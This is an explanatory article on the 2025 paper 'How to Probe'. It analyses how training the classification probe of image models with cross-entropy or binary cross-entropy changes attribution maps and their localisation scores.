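# "How to Probe" (Gairola, Böhle, Locatello and Schiele, 2025): how training the classification layer changes post-hoc explanations of image models

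## What the paper studies and how it scores an explanation

A post-hoc attribution method takes a trained neural network and a single input and computes how much each part of the input contributed to the network's output. For image models, the result is an attribution map, which gives every pixel of the input a number that is positive if the pixel counted for a given class and negative if it counted against it. People use these maps to check what a classifier relies on, for instance whether it recognises a boat by the hull or by the water around it. "Post-hoc" means that the method is applied after training, which can follow whatever recipe suits the task.

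This approach assumes that one can apply the method regardless of how the model was trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on image classifiers. They held nearly the whole network fixed and varied only the training of its last part, which contains less than a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Other researchers had already noticed that explanations can depend on training, though mostly for a single explanation method or a single kind of training. On their conference poster, Gairola and colleagues ask how far the training objective influences the quality of explanations for pretrained models.

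Siddhartha Gairola and Bernt Schiele are at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. Francesco Locatello is at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, which is also Gairola's second affiliation. Moritz Böhle is listed under Kyutai, a French research lab, but a note under the title says he did the work at the Max Planck Institute before joining it. The paper appeared in April 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It builds on earlier research by Böhle, whose publication list on the Max Planck Institute's website includes a 2024 doctoral thesis on inherently interpretable networks and the papers that supplied one of the explanation methods tested here and the main score.

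### From a photograph to a map

Given a photograph of a bighorn sheep, the larger part of the network, called the backbone, turns the pixels into features. These are numbers that respond to visual patterns such as fur or the curve of a horn, though they rarely match such patterns neatly. A common backbone is the ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 features at each position.

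The probe is the small classifier on top. It turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in much of the paper, has 1,000 classes, so the sheep gets 1,000 logits, and the one for "bighorn" should be the highest. In the simplest case, the probe is a single linear layer with one weight for each pairing of a feature with a class. The logit for a class is the weighted sum of the features, averaged over the positions. With a ResNet-50, this layer has about two million weights, or about 8% of the network's total.

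Each attribution map explains one logit, so the same photograph has a different map for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "bighorn" or "tabby cat". For a photograph of a bighorn sheep among rocks, the "bighorn" map should show positive values on the sheep and little on the rocks.

### The attribution methods

Gairola and colleagues tried ten methods, which differ in how much of the network's interior they use.

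Two of the methods work from the gradient, the rate at which a logit changes when a pixel changes slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. If a network is piecewise linear and has no bias terms (constants added inside the layers), the resulting map splits the logit exactly into pixel contributions. Most networks have bias terms, and the map leaves those out, as Böhle, Singh and colleagues point out in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between photograph and baseline.

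Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the logit and works backwards to the pixels. At each layer, it divides the score among the neurons below according to how much each contributed, using rules the user chooses. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found that LRP could outperform every other method they compared, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and that it was sensitive to the network's architecture.

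GradCAM takes the features of the last convolutional layer, near the top of the network, weights each by its gradient and adds them up. This gives a coarse map (7 by 7 in the sheep example), which is then stretched over the photograph. Rao and colleagues observe that this explains only a fraction of the network and is easier than tracing a score all the way to the pixels. Instead of using the gradient, ScoreCAM weights each feature by the class score the network gives when the photograph is masked with that feature's map. ScoreCAM fits both of the labels it has been given, activation-based in the paper (like GradCAM) and perturbation-based in the poster.

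LIME is a perturbation-based method. It hides random selections of image segments, records the class score each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The model's coefficients give the importance of each segment. LIME doesn't need access to the network's internals.

Vision transformers require their own explanation methods. These networks split an image into patches and mix information between them using attention, a table of weights for how much each patch draws on every other. Rollout combines these tables across the layers but ignores all the network's other components. A method by Chefer and colleagues, which the paper abbreviates as CGW1, adds relevance propagation to cover more of the computation. CausalX builds masks from the transformer's patch features and measures how they affect the output.

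The last kind of map is part of the network itself. In a B-cos network every layer rewards alignment between its weights and its input, and every layer acts, for any given input, as a plain matrix multiplication. A chain of matrix multiplications collapses into one. For an input x the whole network therefore computes

output = W(x) · x

where the matrix W(x) depends on x. Each row of W(x) belongs to one class. Multiplying the bighorn row by the pixel values, entry by entry, gives the map for "bighorn", and in a network free of bias terms its entries add up to the bighorn logit. Böhle and colleagues call such a map model-inherent because it comes from the same linear mapping that produces the prediction. Strictly speaking it is no post-hoc explanation. It serves as a useful comparison all the same, since a flaw that also appears in B-cos maps can hardly come from a poor approximation of the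 network.

For most of these methods (Gairola and colleagues name LRP, B-cos, LIME, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients) a linear probe leads to a simple relation. The map for a class is a weighted sum of the maps one would obtain for the individual backbone features:

map for class c = Σ (weight of feature k for class c) × (map for feature k)

"How to Probe" takes this to mean that the maps directly reflect how interpretable the backbone is. The probe has an equally direct role in the equation, since the backbone determines the map of each feature and the probe's weights determine the sign and strength of that map in the total.

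### The procedure

The work starts with pretraining, the long and expensive stage that gives the backbone its features. Gairola and colleagues compared backbones from five recipes, covering both convolutional networks and vision transformers:

- Supervised training uses photographs with class labels.
- MoCov2 uses no labels. It pulls together the features of two altered versions of one photograph and pushes them away from those of other photographs.
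- BYOL also starts from two altered versions, but trains the network to predict the features of one from the other, without any contrast to other photographs.
- DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of the same photograph.
- CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, by matching each image to its own text.

The three label-free recipes are called self-supervised. "How to Probe" is also the first to train B-cos backbones this way, and it reports that they kept both their performance and their interpretability.

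After pretraining, they froze the backbone's weights, so any difference between two models with the same backbone and different probes must come from the probes. Freezing also let them compare the five recipes on equal terms. A self-supervised backbone has no output for a class such as "bighorn", so it has no class score to explain until a probe is added.

Gairola and colleagues then trained probes with one, two or three layers, using either cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy as the loss function. On ImageNet, they trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) in batches of 256 with Adam, a standard optimiser. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so they also used VOC and COCO, two datasets whose photographs often contain objects of several classes.

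A probe usually classifies the average of the features over all positions (average pooling). Gairola and colleagues instead applied the probe before the pooling, as a 1×1 convolution, so that it classifies the features at every position separately and the pooling averages the resulting scores. For a linear probe, both orders give the same logit, because the average of weighted sums equals the weighted sum of averages. For a probe with several layers, the logits differ because of the non-linearities between the layers. Classifying each position separately keeps each piece of evidence tied to a place in the image. It also lets a convolutional network process images larger than those it was trained on, which the main test requires.

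With the probe trained, the authors computed attribution maps for its logits and scored them.

### Scoring where the attribution falls

No one has a correct attribution map to compare against, so the scores rest on proxies. Two of them measure localisation with one formula. Choose the region R of the image where evidence for the class ought to lie, and write A⁺ for the sum of the positive attribution in an area. Then

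score = A⁺(R) / A⁺(whole image)

Neither sum includes negative attribution. Suppose the map for "bighorn" has 45 units of positive attribution inside R and 30 outside. The score is 45/75, or 60%, even if the map also contains 200 units of negative attribution, wherever they fall.

The grid pointing game, GridPG, applies the formula to an artificial picture made of several photographs, each from a different class. The region R is the cell that holds the photograph of the class in question:

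GridPG = A⁺(cell of the class) / A⁺(whole grid)

A perfect map scores 100%. The grids are 3×3, so a map that spreads its positive attribution evenly over the picture scores 1/9, or 11.1%, and that is the level of chance. (On a 2×2 grid chance would be 25%, so scores from grids of different sizes do not compare directly.)

This form of the test comes from an earlier paper by Böhle and colleagues, *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021), which also explains that a map can single out the sheep only if the network recognises the sheep in that photograph alone. Grids therefore use photographs that the model classifies correctly and with high confidence. Böhle and colleagues built 500 grids from the most confidently classified photographs for their B-cos study, and Rao and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.99. The filters of a convolutional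 network then run over the whole grid at once, the probe scores every position, and the pooling yields one logit per class for the entire picture, so all nine photographs can influence the bighorn logit.

The energy pointing game, EPG, uses ordinary photographs in which annotators have drawn boxes around the objects:

EPG = A⁺(boxes of the class) / A⁺(whole image)

Gairola and colleagues applied EPG to VOC and COCO, and to ImageNet, whose validation images come with bounding boxes. The chance score varies by image, because a map that spreads attribution evenly scores the share of the image that the boxes cover. A score of 40% is therefore poor for a sheep that fills 40% of the image but good for a bird that fills 2%.

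### Scoring the map in other ways

Pixel deletion tests how well a map ranks pixels by importance. It removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those ranked least important, and records the model's confidence in the class as it does so. If the ranking is right, the first pixels removed are irrelevant or count against the class, so the confidence holds steady or even rises for a while. An early fall means that the map gave a low rank to pixels the model needed. Following earlier work, *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* notes that deleting the most important pixels first creates artefacts in the regions that matter most and is potentially less stable.

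Compactness measures how strongly a map concentrates its values in a few pixels. It is calculated with the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality. Chalasani and colleagues applied the index to attributions in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018). They took the absolute value of every attribution, so negative values count as much as positive ones, unlike in the localisation scores. The index is 0 when all pixels have equal values and approaches 1 when only one pixel has a nonzero value.

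Complexity is the entropy of the map, −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of the total importance. Entropy is highest when the importance is spread evenly and zero when it is all on one pixel, so lower values mean a simpler map. Neither compactness nor complexity depends on where the importance lies, so a map that put all of it on one stone behind the sheep would score very well on both.

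## Choosing the loss: why cross-entropy leaves the attribution map undetermined

Training finds the probe's weights by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Cross-entropy (CE) is the usual loss for photographs with a single label. Very different sets of weights can have exactly the same CE loss, which matters a great deal for attribution but hardly at all for accuracy. Gairola and colleagues offer this as the reason their CE probes gave worse maps than probes trained with binary cross-entropy (BCE).

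### The two losses

Write z_c for the logit of class c and t for the correct class. CE turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function and penalises a low probability for the correct class:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

CE = −log p_t

The probabilities add up to one, so the classes compete. Raising the correct logit lowers the loss, and so does lowering the others.

BCE treats each class as its own yes-or-no question. It uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns one logit into one probability without regard to the rest:

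BCE = −log σ(z_t) − Σ_{c≠t} log(1 − σ(z_c))

(Some software divides the sum by the number of classes, which does not affect the argument.) A logit of 0 always means a probability of 50% here, whereas under softmax the probability also depends on the other logits.

### Same predictions, different maps

Add the same number s to every logit, and the softmax probabilities stay as they were:

exp(z_c + s) / Σ_j exp(z_j + s) = exp(s) · exp(z_c) / (exp(s) · Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_c

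This property is called shift invariance. The number s can differ between photographs, as long as it is the same for every class within a photograph.

A linear probe can produce such a shift through its weights. Let f be the pooled features of a photograph and w_c the weight vector of class c, so that z_c = w_c · f. Now take any vector v and add it to the weights of every class:

(w_c + v) · f = z_c + v · f

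The extra term v · f doesn't depend on c. The new probe therefore gives the same probabilities as the old one on every photograph, whether or not the photograph was in the training set. On a ResNet-50, v has 2,048 entries, each of which can take any value, so infinitely many probes share one set of predictions. Their maps, as weighted sums of the feature maps, differ:

new map for class c = old map for class c + Σ_k v_k × (map for feature k)

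Adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds the same extra map to every class's attribution. If v puts a large positive weight on a feature that responds to rock, the rocks behind the sheep count as evidence for "bighorn", and equally for "tabby cat" and the other 998 classes. These contributions cancel in the softmax, but they remain in an attribution map because it explains one logit at a time.

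To show how large the effect can be, Gairola and colleagues built two models that make the same predictions and computed an LRP map from each for the class "bighorn". One map scored 65.7% on the grid pointing game (GridPG) and the other scored 11.9%, barely above chance.

A small calculation makes the mechanism visible. Take a grid of four photographs, in which the cells contribute 6, 1, −1 and 0.5 to the logit of a class whose photograph is in the first cell. Then add the same offset to each cell's contribution, for this class and for every other class:

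| Offset per cell | Contributions | Logit | GridPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6, 1, −1, 0.5 | 6.5 | 80% |
| +3 | 9, 4, 2, 3.5 | 18.5 | 49% |
| +100 | 106, 101, 99, 100.5 | 406.5 | 26% |
| −3 | 3, −2, −4, −2.5 | −5.5 | 100% |

The softmax probabilities are identical in all four rows. A large positive offset drowns the differences between the cells and drives the score towards chance, here 25%. A moderate negative offset pushes the wrong cells below zero, where GridPG ignores them, and the score becomes perfect. (An offset of −7 would leave no positive attribution anywhere, and the score would be undefined.)

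Srinivas and Fleuret made this observation before "How to Probe", in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). They pointed out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily, while the loss and its gradient with respect to the input stay the same. They concluded that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". They also advised that pixel-deletion tests measure the class probability or the accuracy rather than the logit.

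Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this algebra in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, using VGG19, an older convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's final outputs did not change. GradCAM maps computed from the logits now highlighted the upper-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from the softmax probabilities stayed the same. Lerma and Lucas expect many of the same considerations to apply to LRP, the method in the bighorn example.

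### What binary cross-entropy changes

Unlike CE, BCE changes when the same constant is added to every logit. If the correct class has a logit of 4 and the only other class has a logit of −4, both sigmoid outputs are close to their targets and BCE is 0.036. Adding 2 to both logits, for 6 and −2, slightly improves the prediction for the correct class but gives the wrong class a probability of 12%, so BCE rises to 0.129. CE is 0.0003 in both cases.

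A shift in the other direction is just as costly in this example, because logits of 2 and −6 also give 0.129. In general, the slope of BCE with respect to a common shift s is

Σ_c σ(z_c + s) − 1

for a photograph with one label. The slope is zero at exactly one value of s, the one at which the sigmoid probabilities add up to one. CE leaves the common offset of a photograph's logits open, and BCE settles it. On their conference slides, Gairola and colleagues put the contrast in terms of signs: under CE the positive and negative attributions are "NOT calibrated", whereas BCE penalises a shift in the logits of the wrong classes.

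### Does training make use of the freedom?

The argument so far proves that a cross-entropy probe could have a bad attribution map without having a higher loss. It doesn't prove that training produces such a probe, and "How to Probe" presents the link to the measured scores as a hypothesis.

The way CE probes learn gives reason to doubt that they end up with a large vector v shared by all classes. The gradient of CE with respect to the logit z_c is p_c − y_c, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both p_c and y_c sum to one over the classes, so these gradients sum to zero. The gradient for the weight vector w_c is (p_c − y_c)f, so the weight gradients also sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the mean of the 1,000 weight vectors. With so many randomly initialized classes, that mean usually starts near zero, and it stays there during training.

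The altered VGG19 is consistent with this. Lerma and Lucas show that the loss has no gradient with respect to their added term, and conclude that further training cannot remove it. For the same reason, the loss does not drive training to create it. They inserted the connection by hand, and although they think the problem could conceivably also arise unintentionally, their experiment does not show this happening.

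Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of logits look so orderly in ordinary networks trained with CE, given that they can be arbitrary. They suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like, since exp(z_c) can be read as an unnormalised probability density over images, and that ordinary training happens to bring this density close to the real one. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training term that improves the match. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Whether or not their explanation is right, not every network trained with CE has an arbitrary map, even though CE allows one.

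Gairola and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that can shift the mean of the class weight vectors because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. Suppose the gradients for one feature's weights to three classes are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Under gradient descent the three steps cancel, leaving their mean unchanged. Adam's first step has the same length for all three weights, so one goes up, two go down, and the mean drops by a third of a step. Over 100 epochs the mean vector can drift, and nothing in CE counteracts this. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, would counteract it, but the paper reports weight decay only for networks trained end to end. The CE probes may therefore have acquired a sizeable common vector, though the theory does not determine the size or direction of the drift.

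One could find out without training anything. Subtract the mean weight vector from the weights of every class:

w_c − (1/C) Σ_j w_j

where C is the number of classes. By shift invariance the CE probe's predictions stay exactly the same, and whatever common vector it had acquired is gone. If the maps of the centred probe scored as well as those of a BCE probe, the offset would be the explanation. If most of the gap remained, BCE would have to owe its advantage to something else, such as the way it treats each class separately. The fair version of the test would centre the maps of both probes. The paper reports no such control, and of everything missing from its case for the mechanism this would be the cheapest to supply.

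In the table of offsets, a negative offset alone raised GridPG from 80% to 100% without changing the differences between the cells. BCE with many classes may encourage such an offset. Each ImageNet photograph has one class whose logit should be high and 999 whose logits should be low. If all logits are zero, the sigmoid probabilities add up to 500, whereas the best common shift would make them add up to one. For a probe that gives every class the same logit, that logit would be about −6.9. If the probe has a separate constant for each class, the constant can supply this shift without affecting the map. Otherwise the weights have to supply it through negative contributions from across the image, which would push weakly positive regions below zero.

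This is an inference from the formulas, and no experiment in the paper isolates the effect. In a cell-by-cell calculation like the one above, a negative offset raises the score only if the correct cell is above the average of the positive cells, so a map that spreads its attribution evenly gains nothing. The offset can bring the score to 100% only if the correct cell has the highest value. Pixel deletion is a useful second check because a uniform offset doesn't change the ranking of the pixels.

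### Binary cross-entropy in B-cos networks

Böhle and Schiele had used BCE for years before *How to Probe* compared it with CE on frozen backbones. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) trained their first B-cos models with BCE because it directly rewards a large logit for the correct class. The output of a B-cos layer has an upper bound, which it reaches only when the layer's weights point in the same direction as its input. Training that raises the outputs therefore also aligns the weights with the input. The 2022 paper's argument for BCE did not involve shift invariance.

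Work with larger models showed that BCE was not enough. In their 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues describe BCE-trained networks, including a ResNet-18, whose maps highlighted the edges of the image for every photograph. An edge or corner contributed strongly and positively to every class. The models then seemed to keep the scores of the wrong classes low by using the object's features as evidence against them. The theory leads us to expect such a shared positive map from CE, but it also appeared under BCE.

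BCE constrains the total of a map but not its layout. In the earlier example, the four cells contributed 6, 1, −1 and 0.5. If 3 moves from the first cell to the second for every class, the contributions become 3, 4, −1 and 0.5. The logit is still 6.5, so CE and BCE are both unchanged, but GridPG falls from 80% to 40%. A whole network can make such a transfer in many ways. A linear probe on a frozen backbone has fewer, because the added vector v would have to satisfy v · f = 0 across many photographs. This is a good reason to expect BCE to be more effective for probes than it was for networks trained in full. Even for probes, though, a loss can determine the map without making it a good one.

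Böhle and colleagues applied the centring operation described above to a BCE model, subtracting the average logit over all classes and explaining the remainder. The edges disappeared and the maps became specific to the object again. They nevertheless chose to make two adjustments to the training instead, without changing how they computed the explanations.

The first is a fixed constant of log(1/(C−1)) added to each logit before the sigmoid. It is about −2.2 for ten classes and, as calculated earlier, −6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000. A network whose own output is zero then assigns each class a probability of 1/C, so it doesn't need negative contributions just to keep the wrong classes improbable. This alone did not fix the problem in models with normalisation layers when there were many classes, so on ImageNet the target for every wrong class was also raised from 0 to 1/C. With a target of 0, the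 loss keeps falling as a wrong class's logit decreases, whereas with 1/C it is lowest when the network's own output for that class is exactly zero and rises if negative evidence pushes the output lower. The retrained model's attribution maps concentrated on the objects.

Anyone who trains a BCE probe on many classes has to decide whether to include the constant and whether to soften the targets. Both choices shift the zero point of the attribution map, and every score that counts only positive attribution depends on where zero is. A comparison between "BCE" and "CE" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies both settings.

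### Remedies that keep the trained probe

Someone who already has a CE probe can keep it and avoid the arbitrary offset by explaining a quantity in which the offset cancels.

The simplest option is to explain the difference between two logits. Böhle and colleagues did this for photographs on which a B-cos DenseNet-121 was uncertain between two classes. They subtracted one class's map from the other's, which left positive values where the image supported the first class more and negative values where it supported the second more. The subtraction cancels any map common to both classes. However, the result explains only why the model favours one class over another, such as "bighorn" over "ibex", and the user has to choose the class to compare against.

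Centring the logits avoids having to choose a comparison class. The logit of a class minus the mean of all logits equals the average of its differences from every class, so the map shows the evidence for "bighorn" compared with the average class. For an ordinary linear probe, it is enough to subtract the mean weight vector from each class's weights once. A B-cos layer scales each weight vector to length one, so its weights can't be edited this way, but subtracting the average of the class maps from each map has the same effect. On ImageNet, the average class is a mixture of dogs, birds, vehicles and kitchenware. Few users would ask for that comparison, but it treats every class alike.

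Post-softmax scores, the remedy that Lerma and Lucas favour, are a third kind of average. For the logarithm of the probability, the gradient is

∇ log p_c = Σ_j p_j (∇z_c − ∇z_j)

so each rival counts in proportion to the probability that the model gives it. The offset cancels, and the comparison is with the classes that were really in contention. The drawback appears when the model is confident. At p_c = 0.99 all the rivals together have a weight of 0.01, the gradient is usually tiny, and the map may rest on one or two classes that the model had all but excluded. Scores such as GridPG are ratios and do not depend on the overall size of the values, but numerical noise becomes a concern.

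GridPG doesn't compare these remedies fairly. When "bighorn" is the target in a grid of nine photographs, the other classes with the highest scores will often be those of the other eight photographs. A tabby cat in the next cell is evidence for "tabby cat", so its pixels tend to get negative values in a map that contrasts "bighorn" with "tabby cat", and GridPG ignores negative values. A contrastive map would probably score well partly for that reason, so it would also need to be tested on ordinary photographs.

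More recently, *Beyond Softmax* (2025), a British Machine Vision Conference paper, has gone back to changing the model. It identifies two distortions in class activation maps, the family that includes GradCAM: additive shifts of the logits and a loss of the distinction between positive and negative evidence. It proposes a two-branch architecture with sigmoid outputs. For an existing CE probe, centring is still the smaller intervention because it takes one subtraction and leaves every prediction unchanged.

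## Checking the result: how much the loss changed the attribution maps

Replacing cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy raised the GridPG score of every ResNet-50 in the main comparison by 18 to 72 percentage points. The table gives the scores, in per cent, that Gairola and colleagues obtained on ImageNet with linear probes. The maps come from LRP for the ordinary networks and from the built-in explanations of the B-cos networks. The chance score on these 3×3 grids is 11.1%.

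| Pretraining | LRP: CE | LRP: BCE | Gain | B-cos: CE | B-cos: BCE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | 32 | – | – | – |
| MoCov2 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 48 | 81 | 33 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 18 | 43 | 71 | 28 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 40 | 43 | 80 | 37 |
| Supervised | 9 | 32 | 23 | 15 | 87 | 72 |

Each gain is the difference between two probes trained with different losses on the same frozen backbone. With DINO pretraining and LRP, the share of positive attribution in the correct cell rose from about half to more than nine tenths. Accuracy usually fell by a percentage point or less. The B-cos results are stronger evidence because a B-cos map is an exact breakdown of the logit, so the gain can't come from a quirk of LRP's rules.

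Ordinary vision transformers gained less, between 0.4 and 15.7 points. All the differences are gains, but a gain of 0.4 points could easily disappear with a different sample of grids.

On their poster, Gairola and colleagues state without qualification that "BCE probes localize better than CE probes", and they include ScoreCAM among the methods they used. How to interpret a gain with ScoreCAM depends on whether it weights the features by a class's logit or its softmax probability. A vector common to all classes distorts weights based on logits but cancels in the softmax, so if ScoreCAM uses probabilities, any benefit from BCE must have another cause.

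### Where the gain was weak or missing

Input×Gradient and GradCAM improved consistently only on B-cos models. For Input×Gradient this is no great surprise, since on an ordinary network its map leaves out the bias terms and tends to be noisy whatever the probe. GradCAM is a more awkward exception. With a linear probe on a ResNet-50, its map is, up to a constant factor,

GradCAM map for class c = max(0, Σ_k w_ck × A_k)

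where A_k is the activation map of feature k and w_ck is the probe's weight for that feature and class. Adding a vector v to every class's weights adds Σ_k v_k × A_k inside the brackets. GradCAM is thus fully exposed to the shift that CE permits, and nothing further down in the backbone can blur the effect. If CE training had produced a common vector large enough to drown the evidence in the LRP maps, GradCAM should have suffered as well, and BCE should have repaired it just as reliably.

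One possible reason for the difference is the order in which the methods add and clip contributions. Say one feature in a neighbouring cell contributes +5 to the "bighorn" logit and another contributes −5 at the same position. GradCAM adds them first and gets zero. LRP traces each feature back to the pixels that caused it. If those pixels differ, clipping removes the −5 and leaves 5 units of positive attribution in the wrong cell, where GridPG counts them. A probe that relies less on such cancellation would have better LRP maps and much the same GradCAM maps. Training with BCE may produce such a probe, but this is a conjecture, because nobody has yet measured how much positive and negative evidence cancels under each loss.

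On ordinary photographs with labelled boxes, BCE scored higher on the energy pointing game (EPG) in 11 of 12 comparisons on B-cos models and in 9 of 12 on ordinary models. If each comparison were a coin toss, BCE would win 11 or more of 12 about 0.3% of the time, and 9 or more about 7% of the time. These odds overstate the evidence because several comparisons share a backbone and so are not really independent. The result is still convincing for B-cos models, but it is only a tendency for ordinary models.

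On ordinary backbones, pixel-deletion results improved consistently only for LRP. This supports the LRP result, since BCE can't improve a deletion curve just by moving the map's zero point. For the other methods on these backbones, the support for BCE comes mainly from localisation. Deletion curves are also hard to compare across losses. A softmax probability falls when another class's logit rises, while a sigmoid probability depends on only one logit, so two curves can differ in shape even if the maps rank the pixels equally well.

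BCE is the better choice on nearly every measure for B-cos backbones. For ordinary backbones, the case for BCE is strong if the maps come from LRP, but its benefit needs checking for other attribution methods.

### Does the probe matter more than the pretraining?

Gairola and colleagues put their main conclusion on the poster in one line: "Training of the classification head matters more than pre-training."

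The B-cos results support this claim. With BCE, the scores of the four B-cos backbones span 16 points, from 71 to 87, while changing the loss moved them by 28 to 72 points. With LRP, the claim fails once the supervised and CLIP models are included, because the BCE scores then span 60 points, from 32 to 92, and changing the loss moved no backbone's score by more than 40.

Spans depend on the extreme scores, so it helps to divide up the variance as well. Of the variance among the eight B-cos scores in the table, the loss accounts for 82% and the backbone for 5%, with the rest due to the loss having different effects on different backbones. Among the ten LRP scores, the loss accounts for 35% and the backbone for 63%. With only the three self-supervised backbones, the loss's share under LRP rises to 79%. So the claim holds for B-cos models, and for ordinary models with similar pretraining recipes.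 It is unlikely to hold for every set of backbones, because adding more varied backbones can increase the backbone's share of the variance.

The supervised B-cos network is the most striking case, with the lowest score of the four under CE and the highest under BCE. A researcher who compared pretraining methods by their attribution maps, using the usual CE probes, would have concluded that supervised B-cos features localise badly. For LRP, the choice of loss changes the five backbones' scores but not their order.

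Later work shows how much the backbone can still contribute. Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once to Explain*, converted large pretrained vision transformers into B-cos networks by training a B-cos copy to reproduce the original's features. They then froze each backbone and trained linear probes under the same protocol. For DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO, the base-size model scored 62.0% on GridPG with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, and its B-cos counterpart scored 82.7% with its own maps. Across eight backbones the increase was 16 to 30 points. (These are 2×2 grids with a chance level of 25%, so the scores do not line up with those in the table above.)

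That comparison changes the explanation method along with the backbone. Maser and colleagues therefore also applied the same post-hoc methods to both versions of the base-size DINOv3 model. Scores rose by up to about 30% for Integrated Gradients and two attention-based methods, but not for AttnLRP. They cite "How to Probe" for similar findings on the advantage of B-cos models, not on the effect of the loss. Their experiments don't compare CE with BCE, so they are not a replication of "How to Probe". Whether BCE helps as much on DINOv3 or SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, remains to be tested.

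### Rollout and the scores at chance level

Rollout's score on the transformers changed when the loss did, which seems impossible at first because Rollout, as usually described, does not use the probe.

If an attribution map is the same for every class, each class in a nine-cell grid scores the share of positive attribution that falls in its cell. The nine shares add up to one, so their average is exactly 1/9. A map without class information therefore averages 11.1% with any probe and any selection of photographs, provided that the test scores every cell of each grid. According to the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for health data, its rollout function accepts a target class but ignores it because the method is class-agnostic.

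The most likely explanation is that the code runs a different algorithm that is also called Rollout. Gairola and colleagues took their Rollout code from the repository released with *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), which is also the source of the method abbreviated as CGW1. Towhee, an open-source machine-learning library, contains an adaptation of that repository. In the adaptation, the user picks a class, the program starts a backward pass from that class's output, and "rollout" is one of three modes for turning the result into a map. A map made this way can depend on the probe. This doesn't establish which variant produced the published scores, but readers of Rollout results in this literature should check whether the code takes the class into account.

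The same arithmetic applies to the weakest results in the main table, where CE probes on supervised backbones scored 9% with LRP and 15% with B-cos maps. If the extra map that a common vector adds to every class outweighed everything else, the average score would be 11.1%, as it is for a class-agnostic map. Both scores are close to that, so the supervised networks are the best candidates for the mechanism that Gairola and colleagues propose.

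The near-chance scores are also the results that fit least well with earlier tests. LRP with well-chosen rules did better than other methods in the grid tests by Rao and colleagues, which would be unlikely if ordinary supervised classifiers normally had LRP maps at chance level. Maser and colleagues also report 55.8% for a supervised vision transformer with AttnLRP, well above the 25% expected by chance on their grids, though with another architecture and another version of LRP. The near-chance scores may therefore come from retraining the last layer with CE, or from LRP rules that suit this network badly, although unsuitable LRP rules would not explain the B-cos score of 15%. Scoring the supervised network's original classification layer on the same grids, with the same rules, would distinguish between the two explanations.

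### Which photographs and maps enter the score

Each model's GridPG score comes from grids of its own most confident images, so two probes on one backbone can be tested on different photographs. The two losses also define confidence differently. A BCE probe reaches 99% confidence when the logit of the class is 4.6, regardless of the other classes. A CE probe's confidence depends only on how far that logit is above the others, and if the other 999 were all equal, the gap would have to be 11.5. The photographs selected for the two probes may therefore differ in how large or how isolated the object is, and either could affect localisation. This is unlikely to explain differences of 30 or 70 points, but it could explain the smaller gains on transformers. A cleaner comparison would build the grids from photographs that both probes classify with confidence.

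The scoring also drops cases without any positive attribution, where the formula would divide by zero. This can inflate a model's score. If 20 of 100 maps had no positive attribution and the other 80 averaged 80%, the reported score would be 80%, but counting the empty maps as 0% would lower it to 64%.

But this rule probably doesn't favour BCE. A photograph that a BCE probe classifies with high confidence has a clearly positive logit. If the attribution map sums to the logit, as in a bias-free B-cos network, it must contain some positive attribution, most of which should remain when the photograph becomes one cell of a grid. This isn't guaranteed with CE, because adding the same offset to every logit can make them all negative without changing the confidence. If empty maps were frequent, they would most likely come from the CE probes, and leaving them out would make the reported gap too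 small. The number of dropped cases for each loss would show whether the rule favours either one.

### Better localised, but more faithful?

A map is faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its output, and well localised if its positive values fall where a person expects them. The B-cos results show that a faithful map can be poorly localised. The supervised B-cos network scored 15% for localisation with a CE probe and 87% with a BCE probe, but both maps are equally faithful because each is an exact decomposition of its logit. The map with the lower score describes a logit that includes evidence shared by many classes.

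BCE therefore improves the logit being explained rather than the accuracy of the explanation method. This may be just as valuable to a user, since a logit free of irrelevant contributions is easier to interpret. But a higher GridPG score doesn't prove that a map reflects its model more faithfully.

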